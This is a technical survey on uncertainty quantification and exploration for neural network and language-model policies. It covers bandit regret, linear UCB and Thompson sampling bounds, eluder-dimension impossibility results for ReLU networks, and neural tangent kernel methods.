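# Uncertainty Quantification for Large Neural Network Policies and the Open Problem of Exploration

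## What an exploring model must know about its own ignorance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning where a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score (the reward), and adjusts to take high-scoring actions more often. Game-playing programs learn this way, and so do large language models later in training, after they have learned to predict text. The system gets a score only for the action it took, so if it always takes the action with the best record so far, it may never try a better one. Exploration means choosing actions for what the system can learn from them as well as for their expected reward.

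To explore well, a learner needs to estimate its own ignorance, since repeating what it already understands teaches it little. The field of uncertainty quantification tries to supply such estimates. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe it as an open research problem and add that nobody can currently give mathematical guarantees for it without unrealistic assumptions. Linear models are the exception because the estimate has an exact formula for them, and much of the work on neural networks tries to extend that formula.

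### A bandit whose actions are responses

The standard toy model of exploration is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A gambler chooses among several levers that pay out at different, unknown rates, and trying one to learn its rate means giving up a pull on the lever that has paid best so far. *POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) describes a close relative, the contextual bandit, as the standard setting for fine-tuning language models. In each round, the model receives a prompt $x$, writes a response $y$ and receives a reward $r(x,y)$. The whole response counts as a single action, so the number of available actions is astronomical even for short answers. A policy is the rule a model uses to pick actions, which for a language model is its probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt.

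Exploration is usually measured by regret, which is the total reward the learner would have collected by taking the best action in every round, minus the expected reward from the actions it took. At a minimum, regret divided by the number of rounds should go to zero as the rounds increase, which means that the learner loses less and less reward per round, on average, from not knowing the best action.

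*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that shows why average scores are not enough. A learner has tried action 1 a thousand times with 600 successes, action 2 a thousand times with 400 successes, and action 3 five times with 2 successes. A greedy learner takes action 1 from then on. Actions 2 and 3 both have an estimated success rate of about 0.4, but there is much more reason to try action 3 again. Action 2 is almost certainly worse than action 1, while action 3 might well be better, because five trials provide little evidence. A common remedy is to take a random action occasionally, but half of the random trials spent away from action 1 are then wasted on action 2. The wasted share grows with the number of actions, and would be nearly total for a policy over all possible texts.

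Action 3 differs from the others in its epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink to nothing with enough of it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, so it remains however much data the learner collects. Action 1 has plenty of it, since each try has a 40% chance of failing. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, review attempts to formalize the distinction, which is less firm than it sounds. A coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, treat the split as a modeling convention that depends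 on the chosen model and inputs. The distinction is still usable for exploration, because a learner has certain inputs and can collect certain data, and what matters in practice is whether those data could change its choice.

### Two prompts with the same probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every response, but those probabilities don't distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to missing knowledge. Suppose one user asks a model to call the toss of a fair coin, and the model answers "heads" or "tails" with equal probability. Another user asks whether a certain village had a railway station in 1900. The training data hardly mention the village, and the model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability. In both cases, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

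Suppose each prompt comes up 100 times, with a new coin toss each time. On the coin prompt, every strategy earns 50 on average, so regret is zero whatever the model does. On the village prompt, the right answer never changes. A learner that tries one answer, uses the reward to work out which answer is right, and then always gives that answer earns 99.5 on average, while a model that keeps splitting its answers evenly earns 50. The policy's probabilities are the same for both prompts, even though exploration gains nothing on the coin prompt and almost half the attainable reward on the village prompt.

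Better calibration would not help. A calibrated model is correct on half of the answers to which it gives 50%, and the model here can satisfy that on both prompts. The missing information concerns several outcomes at once. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Epistemic Neural Networks* with a drawing that people might label "rabbit" or "duck". If a network outputs 0.5 for each label, people may disagree about the drawing, or the network may have seen too few labels. A joint prediction, which gives a probability for each pair of labels that two people might choose, distinguishes these cases. If people disagree, each of the four pairs has probability 0.25, and learning the first label doesn't change the prediction for the second. If the network only lacks data, "rabbit, rabbit" and "duck, duck" each have probability 0.5, and the first label determines the second.

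The gap widens quickly with the number of outcomes. In *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021), one forecaster thinks a coin lands heads with probability 2/3, independently on each toss. Another thinks the coin always lands the same way, with probability 2/3 that it always lands heads. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on the next toss. The first forecaster gives five tails in a row a probability of $1/3^5$, or 1 in 243, while the second still gives it 1 in 3.

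An ordinary network cannot express dependence between outcomes, because the only way to get a joint prediction from it is to multiply its single predictions together, which treats the outcomes as independent. Osband and colleagues prove that a model with nearly perfect joint predictions always supports nearly optimal actions, whereas in some problems actions based on nearly perfect single predictions are no better than random guesses.

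In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) created something close to the two prompts in a controlled experiment. They trained a language model of about 100 million parameters on artificial questions with one-bit answers. For some questions they drew the answer at random once and kept it, so that a model could in principle memorize it. For others they drew a new answer every time. A marker at the start of each question indicated its kind. On example questions of both kinds, the trained model gave the two answers about equal probability. When the researchers put an answer into the prompt and asked again, the model gave that answer more probability, whether or not it was correct, on the questions with fixed answers but not on the others.

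So a network can hold information about its ignorance that its output probabilities do not show. That information is harder to extract on real text, where questions are not marked by type. The same repeat-the-prompt test worked moderately well on the LLaMA family of language models but failed on the Pythia family.

### Uncertainty about the reward and about the weights

Training on rewards pulls the probabilities still further from any measure of evidence. Fine-tuning usually starts from a reference policy, the model as it stood beforehand, and a penalty holds the new policy near it. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the policy that best trades reward against the penalty is

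$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The probability of a response depends on its probability under the reference policy, its estimated reward and $\beta$, but not on the number of observations behind the estimate. Two responses with equal estimates and equal reference probabilities are therefore equally likely, even if one estimate rests on five trials and the other on five thousand.

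A model can represent the missing uncertainty in the reward or in the policy's own weights. Many reward functions remain plausible given the scores or judgments collected so far, and a learner can keep track of that range. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) does this for a language model trained on simulated human preferences. It keeps a single set of weights for the language model and leaves uncertainty about the language model itself to future work. Representing uncertainty about the weights, the billions of numbers that training sets, calls for a Bayesian posterior, which is a probability distribution over all possible settings of the weights given the data. Gillis and Trappenberg note that nobody can compute this posterior exactly except for the simplest networks.

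The two are related but not interchangeable. Very different weights can produce the same behavior, so a wide spread over weights need not mean that any choice is in doubt. In the other direction, a policy may be entirely settled in its weights while the reward that shaped it rested on thin evidence. Menet and colleagues connect the two by reading the formula above backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives

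$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt and so does not affect their ranking. Each policy therefore implies a reward function for which it would be optimal. Several policies, each trained on a differently reweighted version of the data, then amount to several guesses about the reward, and their disagreement can stand in for epistemic uncertainty. This shows that uncertainty held in a policy can do the work of uncertainty about a reward. Whether the disagreement has the right size is a further matter, which the algebra does not settle.

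### Optimism and Thompson sampling

Suppose that a learner does have a trustworthy account of its epistemic uncertainty. There are two classic ways to act on it.

Optimism means treating each action as if it were as good as it could plausibly be given the data. The learner computes an upper limit for the value of every action and takes the action with the highest limit, which is why this is also called the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. In the example with three actions, a reasonable limit is two standard deviations above the estimate. If we assume at the start that all success rates are equally likely, the limits are about 0.63, 0.43 and 0.78, so the learner tries action 3. If action 3 is good, the learner earns a high reward, and if it is bad, its limit falls and the learner switches to another action.

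Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, means drawing one hypothesis from the current beliefs and acting as if it were true. In the same example, the learner draws one plausible success rate for each action and takes the action with the highest draw. Russo and colleagues calculate that it picks actions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are also the probabilities, given the data, that each action is the best one. As evidence accumulates, the learner tries inferior actions less often, without anyone having to schedule the decline.

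Russo and colleagues warn that Thompson sampling draws a plausible success rate rather than a plausible outcome, a distinction that is easy to miss with language models. Ordinary sampling from a language model is another kind of randomness. The model may keep varying its answer to the coin prompt forever, even though there is nothing to learn. Increasing that randomness is closer to taking an occasional random action than to Thompson sampling.

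Training could in principle make a policy's probabilities reflect its uncertainty about which response is best. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proposes training a language model to produce each response with the posterior probability that the response is the best one. Thompson sampling usually draws a reward function and then searches for the response that maximizes it, which is intractable over a huge unstructured set of texts. The trained language model replaces this search, but the method still needs a separate statistical model of the reward to supply the posterior.

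### The linear case in full

For linear models that estimate has an exact form. Let a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, the features, describe each response together with its prompt, and let the expected reward be $\theta_*^\top h$ for some unknown vector $\theta_*$. After each round the learner has one more pair of a feature vector $h_i$ and an observed reward $r_i$. It collects the features in the matrix

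$$S = \lambda I + \sum_i h_i h_i^\top$$

and estimates the unknown vector by regularized least squares, $\hat\theta = S^{-1} \sum_i h_i r_i$. The constant $\lambda > 0$ keeps $S$ invertible before any data arrive and pulls the estimate toward zero. The matrix is a record of which directions in feature space the data have covered, and how often.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, prove that, with high probability, the true vector lies in an ellipsoid around the estimate:

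$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta - \theta_*)^\top S\, (\hat\theta - \theta_*)} \;\le\; c.$$

The ellipsoid is narrow in well-covered directions and long in neglected ones. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a statement about any single response:

$$\big|\hat\theta^\top h - \theta_*^\top h\big| \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{h^\top S^{-1} h}.$$

The width of the interval around the predicted reward is thus proportional to $\sqrt{h^\top S^{-1} h}$. An optimistic learner chooses the response that maximizes $\hat\theta^\top h + c\sqrt{h^\top S^{-1} h}$. The second term, called the elliptical bonus, is an exploration bonus, an amount added to an action's reward because the action is novel or its value is uncertain. Some papers keep the square root. For example, *PC-MLP* (Song and Sun, 2021) uses it in work on simulated robots. Others drop it, including *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls,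 Foster and colleagues, 2025), which takes the features from a language model's hidden states.

A case with two features can be done by hand. Take $\lambda = 1$ and suppose that the learner has observed the feature vector $(1,0)$ nine times. Each observation adds 1 to the top left entry of $S$, so

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

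The squared width $h^\top S^{-1} h$ is 0.1 for $(1,0)$ and 1 for $(0,1)$. The learner has never seen a response with features $(0.6, 0.8)$ either, but its squared width is $0.36 \times 0.1 + 0.64 \times 1 = 0.676$ because it partly resembles the familiar kind.

The bonus can change the learner's decision. Suppose the nine rewards averaged 0.7. The estimate is then $\hat\theta = (0.63, 0)$, whose first entry is slightly below the average because of $\lambda$. With $c = 1$, the optimistic value of $(1,0)$ is $0.63 + \sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.95$ and that of $(0,1)$ is $0 + 1 = 1$, so the learner tries $(0,1)$ even though its estimated reward is lower. If it earns 0.2, the second diagonal entry of $S$ rises to 2, the estimate for $(0,1)$ becomes 0.1, its width falls to about 0.71, and its optimistic value drops to 0.81. The learner therefore returns to $(1,0)$ in the next round.

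Thompson sampling uses the same matrix. If the prior on $\theta_*$ is standard normal and the reward noise has variance 1, the posterior is normal with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $S^{-1}$, and the squared width equals the posterior variance of the expected reward. When the optimistic learner was certain to try $(0,1)$, Thompson sampling would have tried it with a probability of about 27%.

$S$ depends only on the features, not on the observed rewards, so for a fixed $c$ the width for $(1,0)$ shrinks at the same rate whether the rewards are steady or as erratic as coin tosses. After 99 observations the squared width would be 0.01. The noise level affects the widths only through $c$, which scales them all equally. The widths therefore separate the coin from the village, which the policy's output probabilities failed to do.

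When every action has its own feature, as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ do, the squared width is $1/(\lambda + n)$ after $n$ tries, so the bonus depends only on how often the action has been tried. Counting is useless for text, since a model will rarely write the same long response twice. The linear formula extends the count to untried actions, such as $(0.6, 0.8)$, based on their similarity to tried ones. How well this works depends on whether the features capture the similarities that matter for the reward.

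The promise that comes with the formula has two parts. First, the intervals are valid. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for a $\delta$ of the user's choice, they contain the true expected rewards of all actions in all rounds simultaneously. The multiplier that achieves this after $n$ observations is

$$c = R\sqrt{d \log\frac{1 + nL^2/\lambda}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,B,$$

where $R$ bounds the noise, $L$ the length of the feature vectors and $B$ the length of $\theta_*$. The intervals hold although the learner chose its own data, with later choices depending on earlier results. Textbook confidence intervals do not allow for that, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list several earlier papers that went wrong on this point.

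Second, regret grows slowly. If the intervals are valid, the optimistic value of the chosen action is at least as high as the true value of the best action, so the regret in any round is at most $2c$ times the width $w$ of the chosen action. The widths cannot stay large, by a result that *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls the elliptic potential lemma. Each observation multiplies the determinant of $S$ by $1 + w^2$. With $\lambda = 1$ and features of length at most 1, that determinant is at most $(1+n/d)^d$ after $n$ rounds, so the sum of all squared widths is at most $2d\log(1+n/d)$. In the example, the nine squared widths $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots, \tfrac19$ add up to about 2.8, and the determinant went from 1 to 10. A second use of Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the sum of the widths themselves. Total regret is therefore of order $d\sqrt{n}$,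 up to logarithmic factors, and regret per round falls toward zero. This bound is close to the best possible, since *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (2025) proves a lower bound that also grows as $d\sqrt{n}$ for problems of this type.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. The expected reward must be exactly linear in features that the learner has from the start and that never change. The noise must average zero given everything that happened before, and its tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The learner must know the bounds $R$ and $B$ in advance to set $c$. It must also be able to find the response with the highest optimistic value, which is easy with three levers but hard when the options are all possible texts. Even when all these assumptions hold, the regret bound is of little use until $n$ exceeds roughly $d^2$, or about 260,000 rounds for 512 features. The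 proof doesn't apply to a neural network whose features change during training, because this violates the first assumption.

### Fine-tuning from preferences and from checked answers

In fine-tuning from preferences, people (or a program that simulates them) see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. A reward model, a network trained on these choices to score responses, then supplies the rewards for training the policy. Asghari and colleagues build theirs from a copy of the language model, with a small added part that turns its last internal vector into a single score. The Bradley–Terry formula links scores to choices:

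$$P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. A 1-point lead means the higher-scoring response is predicted to win about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. As with the two prompts, a predicted 50% may mean that people are evenly split or that the reward model was trained on too few comparisons of that kind.

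When a program can check the answer, no reward model is necessary. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct or the unit tests pass, and is usually 1 or 0. The remaining uncertainty is about which untried responses would pass. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this setting, samples a group of responses to the same prompt. It scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, while limiting the size of each step and usually penalizing distance from the reference policy. If 2 of 8 responses are correct, each correct one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group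 varied, not how much evidence the model has. If all 8 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

The usual measure of what such a model can still find is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of about 63%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that plugging an estimated success rate $p$ into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives values that are too low on average. The paper instead samples $n \ge k$ responses, counts the correct ones, and computes the chance that $k$ responses chosen at random from the $n$ include at least one correct response.

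## Proofs about neural networks in general

The guarantee for linear models requires fixed features, but a neural network changes its features as it trains. Theorists use the eluder dimension to study how much of the guarantee could extend to neural networks. Introduced by Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy in 2013, it measures how long a learner choosing from a given class of functions can keep making wrong predictions despite fitting all its past data. The eluder dimension is small for linear functions but enormous for even the simplest neural networks.

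### How long a class of functions can keep surprising a learner

The definition starts with a class of functions that might describe the reward, one of which, $f^*$, is the true one, and with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, work with a sequence of inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ in which each input $x_i$ comes with a wrong hypothesis $f_i$ from the class. Each pair must satisfy two conditions:

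$$|f_i(x_i) - f^*(x_i)| > \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{j<i}\big(f_i(x_j) - f^*(x_j)\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2.$$

The sum on the right means that $f_i$ almost exactly matches the true function on every earlier input, so a learner that has seen only those inputs cannot rule it out. The inequality on the left means that $f_i$ is still wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ at the new input. The eluder dimension at scale $\varepsilon$ is the length of the longest such sequence, over all choices of the true function and all tolerances of at least $\varepsilon$.

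A learner that knows the exact values of a linear function of two features at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ knows the function everywhere, so no further surprise is possible. If it knows the values only to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, a few more surprises are possible, and the eluder dimension for $d$ features is of order $d\log(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ bounds the length of the parameter vector. The entries of a lookup table, by contrast, are unrelated, so each one can surprise the learner once.

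The link to optimism is easiest to see when rewards have no noise. In round $i$, an optimistic learner considers all functions that fit its past rewards exactly, and picks the function $f_i$ and action $x_i$ with the highest predicted reward. As in the linear case, the predicted reward $f_i(x_i)$ is at least as high as the true reward of the best action, so the round's regret is at most $f_i(x_i) - f^*(x_i)$. Whenever this difference exceeds $\varepsilon$, the functions $f_i$ and $f^*$ meet both conditions above, which can happen in at most $E$ rounds, where $E$ is the eluder dimension. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, total regret over $T$ rounds is therefore at most $E + \varepsilon T$. With noisy rewards, the learner must keep every function that fits nearly as well as the best one, and the bound grows roughly as $\sqrt{E\,T}$, multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the class.

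A class of functions can have a small eluder dimension without being linear. Li and colleagues give the example of the parity functions, each of which multiplies together some chosen subset of $d$ inputs that are each $+1$ or $-1$. There are $2^d$ parity functions, but the class's eluder dimension is at most $d$. Writing the class as a linear function passed through an increasing curve would take at least $2^{d/2}-1$ features.

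Whether the function has flat regions matters more. If the reward is a linear function passed through a curve whose slope always lies between $\mu$ and $L$, the eluder dimension is at most of order $d\,(L/\mu)^2\log(RL/\varepsilon)$. This bound becomes infinite when $\mu = 0$, as it is for the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a familiar building block of neural networks that returns positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones.

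### A reward confined to a small cap

Li and colleagues show that the infinite bound reflects a real difficulty, using a network with a single ReLU, $\max(\langle\theta,a\rangle + b,\,0)$. The actions $a$ are vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, which together form a sphere. If $\theta$ also has length 1 and $b = -(1-\varepsilon)$, the output is zero everywhere except on a small cap around $\theta$, where it rises to a peak of height $\varepsilon$. Many such caps fit on the sphere without any cap containing the center of another. If the true function is zero everywhere, a learner that has checked all the centers but one still cannot rule out a bump at the last. The eluder dimension is therefore at least the number of caps that fit, which Li and colleagues show is at least $(R/4\varepsilon)^{d/2}$. With $d = 100$, $R = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is $5^{50}$, or about $10^{35}$, for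 a network with 101 parameters.

Dong, Yang and Ma (2022), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, independently found the same exponential growth. They state an exponent of $d-1$ instead of $d/2$, but their proof spaces the centers $\varepsilon$ apart, and caps of height $\varepsilon$ need centers about $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ apart. The smaller exponent is therefore safer to use.

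A large eluder dimension does not by itself prove that a problem is hard, because it appears in an upper bound on regret, and Li and colleagues note that such bounds are sometimes far too loose. But Dong and colleagues prove in a second theorem that, even without noise, the number of samples any algorithm needs to find a nearly best action for a one-layer ReLU network grows exponentially with the input dimension.

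One of their examples is the reward $\max(\langle\theta,a\rangle - 0.9,\,0)$ with an unknown $\theta$. In three dimensions, the cap with a non-zero reward covers 5% of the sphere's surface, so a few dozen random tries would find it. In $d$ dimensions, the share of the sphere where $\langle\theta,a\rangle$ exceeds $t$ is at most $\exp(-d\,t^2/2)$. For $d = 100$ and $t = 0.9$, this bound is about $2.6\times10^{-18}$.

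Choosing each try based on earlier results does not help the learner find the cap, because every reward is zero until the first hit. The learner could therefore have written down its list of tries in advance. If $\theta$ is equally likely to point in any direction, each try on the list lands in the cap with a probability of at most $2.6\times10^{-18}$. At a million tries per second, the learner would need more than 6,000 years for an even chance of hitting the cap. After the first hit the problem becomes easy, because the reward inside the cap is linear and 100 suitable measurements there determine $\theta$ exactly.

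The example also shows that accurate prediction is not enough for exploration. A network that outputs zero for every action is exactly right on all but a $2.6\times10^{-18}$ share of the sphere, so testing it on randomly drawn actions would almost certainly reveal no error. Yet it misses the only actions that give any reward.

Squaring the ReLU unit's output makes the reward smooth, but the difficulty remains because the flat region is still there. A strictly increasing activation with bounded derivatives removes the difficulty for a single unit, because every measurement carries some information about $\theta$. The leaky ReLU is strictly increasing, with a small positive slope where the ordinary ReLU is flat. But a two-layer network can combine a few leaky units into an ordinary ReLU, which makes the eluder dimension exponential again. Dong and colleagues conjecture that the impossibility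 extends to more kinds of activation in deeper networks.

### Optimism with perfect confidence bounds

So far the hidden bump was real, and it is no surprise that a learner struggles to find it. In the third result of Dong and colleagues there is no bump at all. The true reward is linear, but the learner considers two-layer networks of the form

$$\tfrac{1}{64}\langle\theta_1,a\rangle + \alpha\,\max\!\big(\langle\theta_2,a\rangle - \tfrac{31}{32},\,0\big),$$

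with $\alpha$ anywhere between 0 and 1. In truth $\alpha = 0$, so the second term vanishes and the best action, $a = \theta_1$, earns $1/64$.

The learner follows the UCB rule, and its upper limit for each action is the highest reward that any network consistent with all past observations assigns to it. This is the tightest valid limit, and there is no noise, approximation or error in the uncertainty estimate. But until the learner tries an action in the cap around a direction $\theta_2$, a network with $\alpha = 1$ and a bump there fits all the data. For every such direction within 90 degrees of $\theta_1$, the upper limit is at least $1/32$, twice what the best action earns. The learner therefore keeps trying new directions, and each try excludes only the bumps whose caps contain the tried action. For $d = 100$, that is at most $4.2\times10^{-21}$ of all possible centers, so the learner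 needs more than $10^{20}$ steps to rule out a bump and stop exploring. If it had considered only linear functions, 100 observations would have been enough.

In this result, optimism fails even though the learner has a perfect uncertainty estimate. The learner's uncertainty about the bump is real, but resolving it would take more exploration than any learner can do, and the size of an uncertainty interval doesn't indicate how much exploration is needed. The open problem is therefore harder than researchers often suggest when they describe the missing piece as a reliable uncertainty estimate for neural networks, after which optimism would handle exploration.

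Thompson sampling can also fail here. Suppose the learner already knows $\theta_1$ and has a prior with $\alpha$ uniform between 0 and 1 and $\theta_2$ uniform over the sphere. In high dimensions a random $\theta_2$ is nearly perpendicular to $\theta_1$, so the learner chooses the sampled bump over the linear optimum whenever the sampled $\alpha$ exceeds about one half. It therefore spends about half its rounds on actions that earn almost nothing. Each failure rules out only a negligible share of the possible bumps, so this continues for any realistic number of rounds.

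Dong and colleagues respond by aiming only for a local maximum, an action that no small change improves. Their algorithm, ViOlin, has no exploration bonus. It alternates between fitting a model of the reward and taking the action with the highest predicted reward, and it trains the model to predict the reward's slope and curvature as well as its value. When rewards are noise-free, ViOlin provably approaches a local maximum in a number of steps that depends on the complexity of the model class and not on the number of action dimensions. This guarantee doesn't help when the reward is confined to a cap, because every action in the flat region has zero slope and curvature and so already counts as a local maximum.

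### Very wide networks as linear models

The main way around these obstacles is to study networks so wide that they behave like linear models. If each layer has an enormous number of units, training can fit the data while hardly moving any individual weight from its random starting value. Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits*, write the resulting approximation as

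$$f(x; W) \approx f(x; W_0) + (W - W_0)^\top g(x; W_0),$$

where $W_0$ is the vector of starting weights and $g$ is the gradient, which lists how much the output changes per unit change in each weight. The right-hand side is linear in $W$, and the gradient at the start plays the role of a fixed feature vector. The inner product of two inputs' gradients measures how similar the inputs are to the network. As the width goes to infinity, that inner product converges to a fixed function, the neural tangent kernel.

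With fixed features, the linear machinery applies again. Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, built the algorithm NeuralUCB on this idea. In each round it chooses among $K$ actions and takes the one with the highest value of

$$f(x;\theta) + \gamma\sqrt{g(x;\theta)^\top Z^{-1} g(x;\theta)/m}, \qquad Z = \lambda I + \sum_i g_i g_i^\top/m,$$

where $\theta$ now stands for all the network's weights, $m$ is the width of its layers, $\gamma$ scales the bonus and the sum runs over the actions taken so far. The second term is the elliptical bonus with gradients in place of features. NeuralUCB recomputes the gradients as the network trains, and its designers expect this to work better in practice than a variant with gradients frozen at the start.

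*Neural Thompson Sampling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces NeuralTS, the Thompson sampling counterpart. For each action, NeuralTS draws a reward from a normal distribution centered on the network's prediction, with a variance given by the same formula. Drawing one number per action takes much less computation than drawing a complete set of weights.

For both algorithms the proven regret is of order $\tilde d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The number of weights, which would make the bound useless, does not appear. In its place stands the effective dimension,

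$$\tilde d = \frac{\log\det(I + H/\lambda)}{\log(1 + TK/\lambda)},$$

where $H$ is the table of tangent-kernel similarities between all $TK$ inputs that the learner meets. It counts, roughly, how many independent directions the gradients occupy. If all of them lie in a 20-dimensional subspace, $\tilde d$ is at most about 20, however many weights the network has. If instead every input has a gradient of length 1 perpendicular to all the others, $H$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda = 1$, 1,000 rounds and 10 actions per round, $\tilde d$ is then about 750 and the bound is about 24,000. The worst possible regret in 1,000 rounds with rewards between 0 and 1 is 1,000.

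*Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) proves that the analysis itself leads to this kind of failure. The proofs for NeuralUCB and NeuralTS assume that every eigenvalue of $H$ is at least some positive number $\lambda_0$, so that no input is redundant. But each of the $TK$ eigenvalues then adds at least $\log(1+\lambda_0/\lambda)$ to the numerator of $\tilde d$. Unless $\lambda_0$ shrinks as inputs accumulate, $\tilde d$ grows almost in proportion to $T$, and the regret bound grows at least linearly. The paper also shows that an adversary who fixes the inputs and rewards in advance can make the bound grow linearly. The algorithms themselves may do much better, but a bound that grows linearly with time does not rule out a learner that never improves.

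For ReLU networks with inputs on a sphere, the best known general upper bound on the effective dimension is of order $T^{(d-1)/d}$. Salgia and colleagues note that this makes the regret bound trivial for any input dimension above one. They credit Parnian Kassraie and Andreas Krause with fixing this through a modified algorithm whose regret is of order $T^{(2d-1)/(2d)}$. Regret per round then goes to zero, but for $d = 100$ it shrinks as $T^{-0.005}$, so halving it takes $2^{200}$ times as many rounds. Salgia and colleagues extend the analysis to smoother activations, for which the rate approaches $\sqrt{T}$ as the smoothness increases. However, their confidence intervals assume that the inputs are independent of the noise in the rewards, which is no longer true once an algorithm uses past rewards to choose its next input. Algorithms can restore independence by sorting rounds into batches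 within which choices do not depend on the rewards, but according to Salgia and colleagues, algorithms of this type explore too much in experiments.

The proofs also require impractically wide networks. The proof for NeuralUCB needs at least on the order of $T^4K^4$ units per layer, which for 1,000 rounds with 10 actions is $10^{16}$, before constants and other factors. Zhang and colleagues need a still higher power for NeuralTS, but used a width of about 100 in their experiments. The success of these narrow networks is encouraging, but the theorem does not explain it, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the limits of current tangent-kernel theory.

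None of this contradicts the impossibility results. Dong and colleagues observe that the effective dimension for their hidden bumps must be exponential in $d$, since no algorithm can find the maximum faster. The kernel approach thus gives a useful guarantee when the reward is simple in terms of the network's starting gradients. This leaves out much of what makes neural networks attractive, which is the ability to learn features that the random starting weights did not supply.

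Deb and colleagues avoid the effective dimension with an algorithm that uses no uncertainty estimate. It predicts the reward of each of the $K$ actions, and the further an action's prediction is below the highest, the less likely the algorithm is to take it. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, though the proof still assumes very wide networks. The factor $\sqrt{K}$ is small for ten actions but makes the bound useless for text, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ responses of ten tokens each.

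### Restricting the network or the neighborhood

Another approach excludes the hard cases by assumption. Xu, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks*, obtain regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ without any condition on the effective dimension. They assume the reward is a network with one hidden layer of $k$ ReLUs and output weights of one, $\sum_i \max(\langle\theta_i,a\rangle,\,0)$, where each $\theta_i$ has length 1 and no two point in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions.

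The most important restriction is the absence of the constant $b$. Without it, each unit is active on exactly half of the sphere, and no combination of this form can confine the reward to a small cap. Random actions therefore reveal every unit. The algorithm first takes random actions until it has estimated each $\theta_i$ accurately enough to determine which side of the unit's boundary an action is on. The reward is linear within any region that no boundary crosses, so the algorithm can then switch to the standard optimistic method for linear models, with $2kd$ features. It avoids actions close to a boundary, where its estimates might put the action on the wrong side. This doesn't exclude the best action, which under these assumptions always lies some distance from every boundary.

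The $\sqrt{T}$ notation omits large terms. The exploration phase adds regret of order $k^{14}d^7$ or more, which is already about $1.6\times10^{11}$ for two units and ten dimensions. In simulations, Xu and colleagues explored at random for only 20 of 1,000 rounds and had lower regret than several versions of NeuralUCB, so the bound is far too high for typical cases. The theory also covers only networks with one hidden layer.

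More recent work refines the eluder dimension. The ordinary definition counts surprises from every function in the class, including functions so far from the truth that a little data would eliminate them. *Eluder dimension* (Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) counts surprises only from functions whose predictions cause little more loss than those of the true function. Its main example is the logistic model, where the probability of an outcome is $1/(1+e^{-u})$ for a linear function $u$ of the action. The slope of this curve is never zero, but it can be as small as about $e^{-S}$ if parameter vectors can have length $S$.

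They prove that the ordinary eluder dimension of this class grows exponentially with $S$ when $d$ is large enough, but the constant in the exponent is so small that their lower bound becomes large only when $S$ is in the tens of thousands. The localized eluder dimension is of order $d$ times a logarithm. The resulting regret bound moves the factor $e^S$ from the $\sqrt{T}$ term to a term that grows at most logarithmically with $T$. The gain is greatest when the best action rarely incurs a cost, because the leading term shrinks with that cost.

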